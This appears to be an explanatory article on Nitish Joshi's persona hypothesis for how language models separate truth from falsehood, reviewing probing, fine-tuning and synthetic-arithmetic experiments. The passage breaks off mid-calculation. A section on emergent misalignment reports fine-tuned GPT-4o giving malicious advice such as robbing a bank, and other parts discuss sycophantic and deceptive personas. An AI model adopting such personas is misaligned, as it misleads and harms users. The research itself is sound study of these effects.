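# Nitish Joshi on personas as an explanation for truthfulness in language models

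## Nitish Joshi and the persona hypothesis

Nitish Joshi is a machine-learning researcher who studies why language models, the systems behind chatbots, fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. In 2023 he and four co-authors proposed the persona hypothesis to explain how a model could learn to tell true statements from false ones when nobody has labeled them in its training text. The hypothesis is roughly that reliable sources resemble one another, in tone and in what they assert, and that a model that has learned this resemblance can use it to guess what a reliable source would write about other subjects.

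Joshi studied computer science at IIT Bombay, won a US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship in April 2020, and that August began a PhD at New York University under He He, a researcher in natural language processing. His papers from 2019 and 2020 dealt with reading comprehension, question generation and accented speech. His homepage from his first year at NYU gave his interests as robust language understanding and language systems that need few resources. Robustness remained his main theme, and he took up truthfulness later. NYU's *Theses & Reports* includes his 2025 thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization in Language Models*. It is about models that do well on their training data and then fail systematically because they learned a function other than the intended one. By February 2026, NYU's computer science department listed him as a former student in *Alumni*.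 His most recent papers in ML Anthology's *Joshi, Nitish*, all from the 2026 ICLR conference, are about detecting models that cheat or that help with disguised harmful requests, and about biases in the models that developers use to score answers.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (October 2023) set out the hypothesis in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Their revised version for EMNLP, a conference on language processing, kept the title but changed the meaning of "persona" (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024). Joshi shares first authorship with Javier Rando of ETH Zurich. Their co-authors are Abulhair Saparov, Najoung Kim of Boston University, and He He. According to *PhD students*, the member list of He's group, Rando was a visiting student there in 2023 and Saparov was a postdoc until 2024. The hypothesis is the joint work of all five, and the paper does not separate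 Joshi's views from those of the others.

### Truth in unlabelled text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the internet. Joshi and colleagues give the example of the US Centers for Disease Control, which reports that most studies find COVID vaccines safe, and InfoWars, a conspiracy website, which reports that contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Pretraining rewards the model equally for correctly predicting the next token in text from either source.

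On what the paper's authors call the classic view of language models, a model that gets a question about vaccine safety should therefore give whichever answer was most frequent in its training text. Some evidence fits this. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that they wrote so that common human misconceptions would invite false answers. The models they tested repeated the misconceptions, and larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if better prediction meant better imitation of human error. (Jason Wei and colleagues later found that the trend turns around at still larger sizes.)

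Other results fit badly. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe on these to classify one property, such as truthfulness. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one of two verdicts depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. If a probe correctly sorts statements it was not trained on into true and false, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth, in a fairly accessible form.

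By 2023 several groups had found this. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) used no true/false labels. They searched a model's activations for a quantity that behaves consistently across a statement and its negation, and the answers they recovered were more truthful than the ones the model wrote. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) made a model's answers more truthful by altering the activations of selected components while it was answering. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) report in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes tend to be more accurate than a model's own outputs, and that some researchers had concluded from this mismatch that models "lie". Liu and colleagues asked whether the mismatch could have other causes.

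The probes and interventions do not explain where the model got the distinction. It can also be unclear exactly what a probe has found, since a classifier will use anything that separates its two groups of examples. Machine-learning researchers call a feature spurious if it correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, so that relying on it fails elsewhere. TruthfulQA may contain such a feature. Many of its questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the correct reply, and a model could raise its score just by learning to say no. Much of Joshi's other research is about spurious features. They also matter for the persona hypothesis, because a sober tone and a list of citations correlate with truth but do not make a text true.

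### From agents to personas

The hypothesis starts from Jacob Andreas's 2022 paper *Language Models as Agent Models*. Andreas observed that text comes from writers with beliefs and goals, and argued that a language model can infer these from the text so far and continue as that writer would. Models can be expected to do this because it helps them predict text. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, crediting Andreas among others, reasoned in the same way in *The persona selection model* (2026). They argued that a model needs the procedure for multiplication to predict the worked solution that follows "What is 347 × 28?", and needs some model of a particular sort of person to predict what that sort of person writes next.

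Joshi and colleagues use Andreas's word "agent" for a source of text with its own beliefs and style, such as a newspaper or a website. In their example, a model asked "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" accepts the premise and falsely explains that the vaccine is deadly because it contains a live, weakened virus. But when asked "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?", the model answers that they are. The balance of true and false claims in the training text is the same in both cases, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that frequency alone cannot explain the behaviour. On Andreas's account, the first wording suggests an agent who believes the vaccine is deadly, and the model's answer follows that agent's belief.

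One pair of questions is weak evidence, though. A defender of the frequency view could reply that the relevant count is of answers to questions *worded like this one*, and that loaded questions on the internet mostly get loaded answers. Telling the two accounts apart requires testing whether evidence about a source on one subject affects a model's answers on a quite different subject.

Joshi and colleagues go beyond Andreas by arguing that a model needs to connect agents that are truthful in different domains to form a general notion of truth. No source is right about everything or covers everything. A model that kept a separate record for each agent could reproduce the BBC's views on vaccines, but this would not help it with a subject on which the BBC has published nothing. Joshi and colleagues define a persona as a group of agents whose texts share features, so that knowing the group helps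 predict what a member will write. Members of a truthful persona are likely to write true statements. The 2023 version describes a hypothetical model trained on text about some topic from the journal *Science* but not from Wikipedia. If both belong to the truthful persona, because of their formal tone and heavy use of citations, the model can infer that Wikipedia would be truthful on that topic too.

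The 2024 version puts this as a process in two steps. Write λ for a persona, θ for an agent (its beliefs and its style together) and x for a piece of text:

θ ∼ p(θ | λ)

x ∼ p(x | θ)

The sign ∼ means "is a random draw from". The persona determines which agents are likely, and the agent determines which texts are likely. Truthful agents come from the same persona, so they are close together in the space of possible agents. A reader of the text sees only x and has to infer θ and λ.

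The hypothesis then has two parts:

1. Language models infer the persona from the context, whether truthful or untruthful, represent it in their activations, and generate text consistent with it.
2. They can do this only if the agents that produce truthful text in the pretraining data do share a persona, meaning that their texts have features in common.

The first part is about finished models. The authors tested it on a model called Alpaca, using probes and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The second part is about where the ability comes from, and to test it they trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic.

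Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with facts accepted by most experts in the field, and they leave out matters of opinion. They define untruthful text as plausible but wrong material that exists online and could mislead someone, such as conspiracy theories. They exclude hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up without any basis in its training data. This is a large exclusion, since invented court cases and citations are among the errors that chatbot users are most likely to meet. But it follows from the mechanism, because a model can't err by imitating a kind of source unless such a source exists.

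### A worked illustration

Some arithmetic makes the mechanism easier to see. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose there are two personas, equally common. Agents from the truthful one state the truth with probability 0.9 on any topic, and agents from the untruthful one with probability 0.1. A text by an unknown agent opens with a true statement about vaccines. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent belongs to the truthful persona is now

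(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

and the chance that the agent's next statement is true, on whatever topic, is 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second true statement moves both numbers again.

| True statements so far | Probability of the truthful persona | Chance that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | about 0.988 | about 0.89 |

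The last column can never pass 0.9, because even a certain member of the truthful persona is wrong one time in ten.

In a version of this world without personas, each agent is still right on half of all topics, but which half varies randomly from agent to agent. Every true claim and every false one appears exactly as often as before. But a true statement about vaccines now does not help predict whether the same agent will write something true about the weather, and the chance that the next statement is true stays at 0.50 however many statements the reader has seen. This illustrates the second part of the hypothesis, that a model needs truthfulness to be correlated across topics within sources. A larger share of true statements in the data does not substitute for that correlation.

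The same calculation applies to the two vaccine questions, where the model has not yet seen any statement that it could check. Suppose that a question with a false assumption is four times as likely to appear alongside untruthful agents as alongside truthful ones. The wording of the question alone then lowers the probability of the truthful persona from 0.50 to 0.20, and the chance of a true answer falls to 0.26.

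The calculation in the illustration begins by counting a statement as true, but pretraining data doesn't come with labels for which statements are true. A real model can observe which claims and styles of writing occur together. For example, sources that call vaccines safe may also tend to deny that blood type shapes personality, and to write in a certain register. If the sources that agree in this way happen to be accurate, the resulting cluster lines up with truth. But the mathematics does not distinguish truth from any other allegiance that a group of sources might share. Joshi and colleagues openly leave undecided which features group the truthful agents together, and whether the persona represents truth itself or surface features that accompany it.

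### What changed between 2023 and 2024

In the 2023 version, a persona was "a latent variable that emerges during LLM training" and that clusters agents by what they have in common. A latent variable is one that is inferred from its effects because it can't be observed directly. The persona was therefore inside the model, whereas in the 2024 version it is part of the process that produces the data. Personas give rise to agents, agents write the text, and the model may or may not recover this structure afterwards.

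The later definition makes the hypothesis easier to test. If a persona exists only inside a trained model, the main evidence for it is that the model carries truthfulness over from one topic to another. But that is what the persona is meant to explain, so it is unclear what result would count against the hypothesis. If the persona is a property of the data, an experimenter can build one dataset with the persona and one without it, train a model on each, and compare the models. If the model trained without the persona still reliably separated true from false, that would refute the "only if" in part two.

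The authors had already run experiments of this kind for the 2023 version, whose abstract said the ability depends on truthful agents sharing a way of generating text. So the revision mostly brought the definition into line with the experiments. The revised definition is less useful for models trained on the internet, because nobody can remove the shared features from all the reliable sources on the web and train again to see what is lost. And as long as the authors leave those features unspecified, almost any collection of reliable sources will turn out to have something in common. In existing models, only the first part of the hypothesis can be tested directly, that the persona is already present in the activations before the model begins its answer.

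## Evidence from probing and fine-tuning a language model

Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca to test the first part of their hypothesis, that models infer a persona from context and answer accordingly. Stanford researchers made Alpaca in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model to follow instructions. In one experiment, Joshi's team looked for the persona in Alpaca's activations before it answered. In the other, they trained Alpaca to answer some questions truthfully and checked whether it became more truthful on unrelated ones.

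### Predicting the answer from the question

Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca the TruthfulQA questions and recorded its activations at every token and layer. They then generated Alpaca's answers, always taking the most probable next token, and labeled each answer truthful or untruthful using GPT-judge, an OpenAI model they had fine-tuned for this purpose on data released with TruthfulQA. They trained a linear probe on half of the questions to predict these labels from the question's activations alone and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with 20 random seeds.

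Joshi and colleagues scored the probe by weighted F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and then averages the two labels' scores, weighted by label frequency. The probe beat random guessing from very early layers and peaked at about 65% at layer 17. At that layer, it did no better than chance on the instruction, which is the same for all questions, but it improved as the model read more of the question and did best at the end.

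It isn't surprising that the activations contain this information, since Alpaca always took the most probable token and the question therefore fully determined its answer. The finding is that a linear probe can read a modest amount of it, reaching about 70% accuracy at most. Always guessing "untruthful" would be right 61% of the time if Alpaca was truthful on 39% of all the questions, as it was on the test questions in the second experiment. A probe that was also given the finished answer did only slightly better than one given only the question.

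It is less clear what the probe detects. It could be detecting the topic, if Alpaca knows some subjects better than others, so Joshi and colleagues tested the six largest categories separately. The probe beat chance in all but one. It did much better on economics than on stereotypes, which they think may mean that truthful agents form several smaller clusters and no single persona covers every topic. Because the model has not yet written an answer, they think the probe probably detects the question's style or its false presuppositions.

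That fits the hypothesis, under which a loaded question is evidence about who is talking. But the probe would score the same if Alpaca just handled loaded questions badly and had no representation of sources. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Testing that requires changing the model and seeing what happens to its answers.

### Training on one subject, testing on another

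For the second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. They fine-tuned another copy on false answers. Two more copies served as controls, trained on the same number of examples from TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MS MARCO (questions people typed into a search engine). The table gives the percentage of truthful answers with 95% confidence intervals.

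| Test and rater | No fine-tuning | True answers | False answers | TriviaQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 37.8 ± 7.4 |
| TruthfulQA, authors' rating | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 |
| BigBench misconceptions, authors' rating | 54.2 ± 10.7 | 59.4 ± 10.5 | 30.7 ± 9.9 | 45.3 ± 10.7 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

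The effect on TruthfulQA is large in both directions. The authors' ratings are lower than GPT-judge's throughout, and the gain from truthful fine-tuning is 26 points by their ratings and 35 by GPT-judge's.

The questions have no facts in common. A model that learns that blood type does not affect personality does not thereby learn whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Joshi and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to something that controls truthfulness across topics, which they take to be a persona. In their account, fine-tuning maps whatever persona the model infers to the truthful one.

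Two further results fit the persona account. Joshi and colleagues removed whole categories from the training data, such as the 104 questions on misconceptions or the 283 on specialized fields like law and nutrition. Alpaca still became more truthful on the missing category, nearly matching the model trained on every category. Fine-tuning on 20% of TruthfulQA also worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%, and putting 20 answered questions in the prompt substantially improved truthfulness, though 10 did not. If the model already has a truthful persona and fine-tuning only has to select it, a few examples should be enough.

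### Truthfulness or a way of answering

A shortcut would also be quick to learn and would carry over between categories. The facts about blood type and the weather both debunk false beliefs, so a model that has learned to debunk will get both right. Joshi and colleagues concede this possibility in a footnote, giving the frequent "no" as an example.

Later analyses found more such cues in TruthfulQA. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of the benchmark, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, and that the true answers are also slightly longer and more hedged. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom helped create TruthfulQA, responded with a new version in *New,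 improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. It pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer, matched in length and format where possible. They added that their earlier evaluations had not shown models exploiting such cues to a significant extent, but that newer models might.

The criticism applies mostly to multiple choice, and Alpaca wrote its own answers, with no options to compare. But fine-tuning on several hundred true answers is an effective way to teach a model what true answers in this dataset look like. Human raters would not notice that the model was relying on this pattern, because a reflexive "no" to a loaded question is true.

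The controls don't settle the matter either. Joshi and colleagues included them to rule out that Alpaca had merely become better at answering questions. They did not expect trivia to shift the persona, since few false answers to trivia questions circulate online, so reliable and unreliable sources would mostly give the same answers. This explains why the controls did not help, but not why TriviaQA made Alpaca clearly less truthful. Trivia questions nearly always have a short factual answer, so training on them may teach a model to accept the premise and supply a name. If so, the control shows how much performance on TruthfulQA depends on whether a model tends to accept or reject premises, which is the alternative explanation that most needs ruling out.

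The last row of the table is the best check. It uses a different collection of misconceptions, from the large benchmark BigBench. Joshi and colleagues turned its statements into questions with GPT-3.5 and removed topics that TruthfulQA covers, which left 83 questions. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score by 5 points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives an uncertainty of about 15 points either way on that difference, so there may have been no gain. The drop of 23.5 points after untruthful fine-tuning is well outside the uncertainty.

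Training Alpaca on false answers made it less truthful on data outside TruthfulQA, so something more general than the facts must have carried over. It remains unclear whether training on true answers makes it more truthful there. Joshi and colleagues do not conclude that models have robustly learned truthfulness, since the features that group truthful agents could be spurious. But they take the transfer to other data as a sign that these features are "at least somewhat meaningful", which seems right for the transfer of untruthfulness.

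### Emergent misalignment

The clearest later evidence of this sort of transfer is also about bad behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 user requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts. Only the wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and they did so in every field. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

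To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features (2.1 million here), few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then picked the 1,000 features that had become most active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and added or subtracted each to see how the model's behaviour changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", is active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

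A little fine-tuning undid the change. Thirty-five steps on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although the misalignment had come from code. This resembles the result that 20% of TruthfulQA was enough for Alpaca.

Wang and colleagues cite the persona hypothesis as "in line with our findings", and describe Alpaca's fine-tuning as a shift towards a broadly truthful persona. Their study supports the mechanism because the features come from pretraining data, wrong answers in one field make them more active, and they change behaviour in other fields. But it gives less support to the idea of a single persona that controls truthfulness. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a different feature, for sarcasm and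 satire, did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues also use "persona" for a consistent quality of a model's responses, whereas Joshi and colleagues mean a group of sources in the training data.

Anthropic's persona selection model explains these results in much the same way as Joshi and colleagues explain theirs. According to *The persona selection model*, each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. The post uses this to explain why training on the same insecure code does not produce broad misalignment when the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code. Writing it is then evidence of following instructions rather than of malice. In the explanation for Alpaca's trivia control, the effect of an example also depends on what it reveals about its source. The post does not claim that its central idea is original,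 and the earlier discussions it gives as examples include Andreas's paper but not the persona paper.

How far such behaviour spreads follows a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, cite the Alpaca result as one of several surprising cases of transfer. They trained five models from different families to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, then measured how often the behaviour appeared in others. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rate outside the training field was close to linear in the rate inside it, and the line was roughly the same for all five models. Changing the usual training settings moved a model along the line but hardly changed the slope.

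For unsafe answers, though, the slope depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. Models with only the last three layers updated could give equally bad medical advice but less bad advice on home repairs. If fine-tuning only selected a persona, two models that had learned the medical behaviour equally well should extend it equally to other topics. They did not test truthfulness, so it's unknown whether Alpaca's improvement would follow such a line.

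### Role-play and the representation of truth

According to the persona hypothesis, a model answers falsely because it has inferred that the text comes from a source that would give that answer. This leaves open whether the model also represents the false answer as true while giving it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 personas (ten historical figures and five typical people of some era). For each persona, they wrote false statements that the persona would have believed. One of Darwin's is that light travels through a luminiferous aether.

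They trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled the scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Then they measured how far the persona's false beliefs moved up the scale when the model took on the persona. They also had the model assert each claim, challenged it, and recorded how often it stood by the claim. Separately, they tested whether it would reason from the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of their two main models.

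| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| More intensive character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lightly fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, but their representation of truth barely changed. Prompting the model to play the role also changed what it wrote and had little effect on the representation. When challenged, a model often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

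This is a problem for any account on which truth probes only detect what the current persona believes. If they did, a probe should classify the claim that the aether exists as true while the model is playing Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe for whether the persona would endorse a statement, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). Models seem to represent what is true separately from what the character would say.

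But the study doesn't test the contrast that Joshi and colleagues care about. Darwin was careful and honest, and he was wrong about the aether because everyone was. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, he is an agent who probably belongs to the truthful group. Emergent misalignment is closer to an untruthful persona, and the representation did move in that case, but selectively. The figure of +0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, while neutral falsehoods stayed close to 0. A general untruthful persona should have raised neutral falsehoods too. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may track how plausible or likely a statement is.

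### One truthful direction or many

If personas underlie truthfulness, probes that detect personas should work across more situations than probes that detect truth in one dataset. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, which names the persona hypothesis as one of its starting points. They prompted Llama 3.2-3B to answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and did the same for sycophantic and blunt characters. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which the characters differ most. Then they trained probes on only the coordinates along the first three directions instead of the full activations.

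On ten datasets of deception and sycophancy, the restricted probes usually did better than ordinary ones when the training and test datasets differed. They sometimes did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset, which would be expected if the ordinary probes had relied on peculiarities of that dataset. Mahadik and Skapars repeated the comparison on Llama 3-8B with broadly similar results. This evidence for persona coordinates is encouraging but limited, because the models and some of the test sets were small (one had 22 examples). The sycophancy datasets also fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes trained on one did poorly on the other.

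A rival view predicts clusters like these. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model has many truth directions, some of which work in every domain, some in a few, and some in only one. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the other four. But the probes scored only around 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user, and did as badly on statements that followed the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world".

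A probe trained on all the data together worked in every domain, so a general direction does exist. But when Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations, they still found others that identified truth in one domain and were near chance in the rest. They then shifted the activations of Llama 8B along each kind of direction while it answered factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model slightly more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while the general direction made it slightly less confident in them. They note that the test may be unfair to the general direction, which also reflects sycophancy. Still, the persona hypothesis needs a general representation that *controls* truthfulness, and in this test the general direction detected truth well but was poor at making the model more truthful. The variation between topics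 in Alpaca's probes also fits a spectrum at least as well as it fits one persona.

Ying and colleagues' results also bear on the choice of Alpaca. The hypothesis is about what models learn in pretraining, but Alpaca had also been fine-tuned on instructions and answers. That could have taught it to separate reliable from unreliable text, or changed how it does so. *The persona selection model* gives some reason not to worry, because most features that researchers find in pretrained models survive later training, and in one study it cites, fewer than 1% were new. But Ying and colleagues found that later training rearranges how models represent truth. Probes trained on factual and other statements scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic answers in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Alpaca's instruction-tuning was much lighter than the chat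 models' training, so it may have changed less. Running the same experiments on LLaMA itself would test this.

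## Arithmetic experiments on when a truthful persona forms

The second part of Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis is that models need truthful sources to have something in common. To test this, they had to control what a model learned from, so they trained models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic data in which they decided which agents were truthful about what. Joshi later used synthetic data in a similar way to study causal inference.

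### Agents with beliefs about operators

Each training example is an equation with the name of an agent in front:

a | x op y = z

Here a is the agent, x and y are positive whole numbers, op is one of several made-up operators, and z is the answer the agent gives. Every operator has a true reading and a false one. In the paper's example, the true reading of op is addition and the false one is subtraction, so op(3, 2) is either 5 or 1. As in real life, no agent is always right or always wrong. An agent who is truthful about an operator uses its true reading with probability above 0.8, and one who is untruthful about it does so with probability below 0.2.

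The operators in the actual experiments were less familiar. In the probing experiment, the true and false readings both added x, y and a constant, and differed only in the constant. In the generalization experiment, the readings used individual digits of the numbers. For example, the true reading of the fourth operator gives the first two digits of x + x, while the false one adds the last digit of x + y to the first two digits of y. For x = 62 and y = 35, the true answer is 12 and the false answer is 42. Joshi and colleagues chose readings of similar complexity so that a model would learn them at about the same time.

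In these arithmetic experiments, 12 is a better answer than 42 only because the experimenters called it true. A model therefore can't favour the true answers for another reason, such as simplicity. But it can learn only which agents agree with one another, since swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the equations unchanged.

The models are tiny versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. They have four layers, with four attention heads in each, and represent each token with 128 numbers.

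### Probing for truthfulness

The first experiment used four agents and 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. In the data with a truthful persona, agents A and B were truthful on every operator, and C and D on none. In the data without a truthful persona, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators. Joshi and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the model's answer would be true. They used half of the operators for training and the other half for testing, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing which agent was right about which operator.

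The probes had higher F1 scores with the persona than without it, regardless of the number of operators. The scores also varied more between runs without the persona, which Joshi and colleagues attributed to the probes generalizing arbitrarily to unseen operators.

This is weak evidence that the models had grouped the agents, though. The activations at the equals sign have to carry the agent's identity, because the model needs it to answer. A probe trained on half of the operators could therefore learn that A and B are truthful and C and D are not, and be right about the other half too, even if the model kept a separate record for each agent. The datasets also differ in the share of agent-operator pairs that are truthful, which can affect an F1 score by itself. The share is half in the data with the persona, but according to the 2023 version of Joshi and colleagues' paper, each agent in the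 data without it was truthful on only a quarter of the operators.

### Generalizing to an unseen operator

The second experiment is a better test because it shows how the model itself answers when an agent uses an operator which that agent never used in the training data. There are seven agents and four operators. In the training data, A, B and C use all four operators, but D, E, F and G use only the first three. Joshi and colleagues then measured how much probability the model gave to the true answer when D, E, F or G used the fourth operator.

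In the data with a truthful persona, A and B are truthful on all four operators and C is truthful on none. In the data without one, A is truthful on the first and second, B on the third and fourth, and C on the second and fourth. Each of D to G behaves the same way in both datasets, and each is more truthful than the one before, from D, who is wrong on all three operators, to G, who is right on all three.

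With the persona, the model's probability for the true answer rose from D to G. The model generalized untruthfully for D and truthfully for G, and its results for D and G varied much less between runs than those for E and F. Without the persona, there was no consistent trend, and the model generalized untruthfully for G, even though G was the most truthful of the four. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to G's resemblance to A, which agrees with G on the first two operators but is wrong about the fourth.

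The table extends this comparison to the other agents. It shows the number of the first three operators on which each agent matches A, B and C, and the prediction is that the agent will follow its closest match on the fourth. These counts follow from the published design, but the paper does not give them.

| Agent | True on operators | Matches with A, B, C (persona) | Prediction | Matches with A, B, C (no persona) | Prediction |
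|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | 0, 0, 3 | false | 1, 2, 2 | true |
| E | 3 | 1, 1, 2 | false | 0, 3, 1 | true |
| F | 2, 3 | 2, 2, 1 | true | 1, 2, 2 | true |
| G | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 0 | true | 2, 1, 1 | false |

With the persona, the predictions fit the results well. D and G each have a perfect match, which would explain why their results were so stable.

The data without a persona also have a structure, but it works in the opposite direction. D, E and F should all give the true answer, and E most reliably, because E behaves exactly like B. In these data, A, B and C are each right about the fourth operator exactly when they are wrong about the first. A model that learned this simple rule would make the same four predictions as one that copied the closest agent.

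So the experiment compares two kinds of structure but does not show what happens without any. A condition with no structure would need many agents whose beliefs about each operator were independent of their beliefs about the other operators. This is hard to arrange with three agents, since the newcomers will usually be closer to one of the three than to the rest.

It's also unclear how closely the models followed the closest agent. In 2023, Joshi and colleagues ran the experiment four times and described the results without a persona as highly variable, with the probability of the true answer near 0 in some runs and near 1 in others. The 2024 version, where the explanation of G's behaviour appears, used ten runs. If models copied the closest agent, D, E and F should have been consistently truthful, but the paper reports no such pattern.

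The experiment is nonetheless good evidence against the view that models just give the most frequent answer. In both datasets, two of the three agents who use the fourth operator are truthful about it, so a model that relied on frequency would answer for G the same way in both. But the model's answer for G depended on which other agents G resembled. This is evidence that a source's record on some subjects affects what a model predicts it will say on another, which the pair of vaccine questions could not show.

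### Computing both answers

Joshi and colleagues also looked at how a model arrives at an answer that fits the persona. It might infer the persona first and compute only the matching answer, or it might compute both answers and then select one. Using a model trained with the truthful persona, they trained one probe on its last layer to predict the true answer for the fourth operator and another to predict the false answer. The probes predict only the first digit where the two answers differ. As a control, they trained probes to predict the answer a different operator would give.

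| Probe accuracy | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.7% | 91.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Control for true answer | 47.8% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| False answer | 96.4% | 94.7% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| Control for false answer | 24.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

Both answers were far easier to recover than the controls, even the false answer for G and the true one for D. This suggests that the model computes both and picks one according to the persona. If large language models work the same way, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they pick, and it would make sense that a fifth of TruthfulQA was enough for Alpaca. As with the Alpaca probes, though, confirming this would require altering the persona in the model's activations and checking whether the answer switches.

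### How far the arithmetic resembles real text

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between these data and real text. The models receive the agent's name as a token, whereas a language model trained on real text has to infer who might be writing. The truthful agents agree on nearly everything, unlike real experts. True and false answers are equally hard to compute, so the experiments can't show whether truth has an advantage in real text because it is simpler to model.

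In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for such an advantage in data with no agents. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. To score a model, Krestnikov divided the probability it gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

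When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, it scored 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The models mostly had no preference for truth over a consistent falsehood, though the correct answer scored 55.6% against a false rule of a different design.

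People who hold a popular misconception tend to make the same claim, so popular misconceptions are consistent falsehoods. If Krestnikov's result carries over to ordinary language, simplicity gives truth little advantage in the cases the persona hypothesis addresses, and the assumption of equal difficulty does little harm there. The assumption would matter more for careless mistakes, which vary from writer to writer.

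### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Models may not need to identify a source. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. They present it as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis.

Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The first and third are subjects, such as the capital of France or Churchill's nationality, and each is followed by an attribute, such as Paris or British. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The examples have no author or style, so the only clue to whether the second attribute will be correct is whether the first one was.

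A short calculation shows what a model gains by using this clue. Let N be the number of possible attributes, and suppose that it is large. A model that ignores the clue does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the others. Its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is then

H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ N, where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

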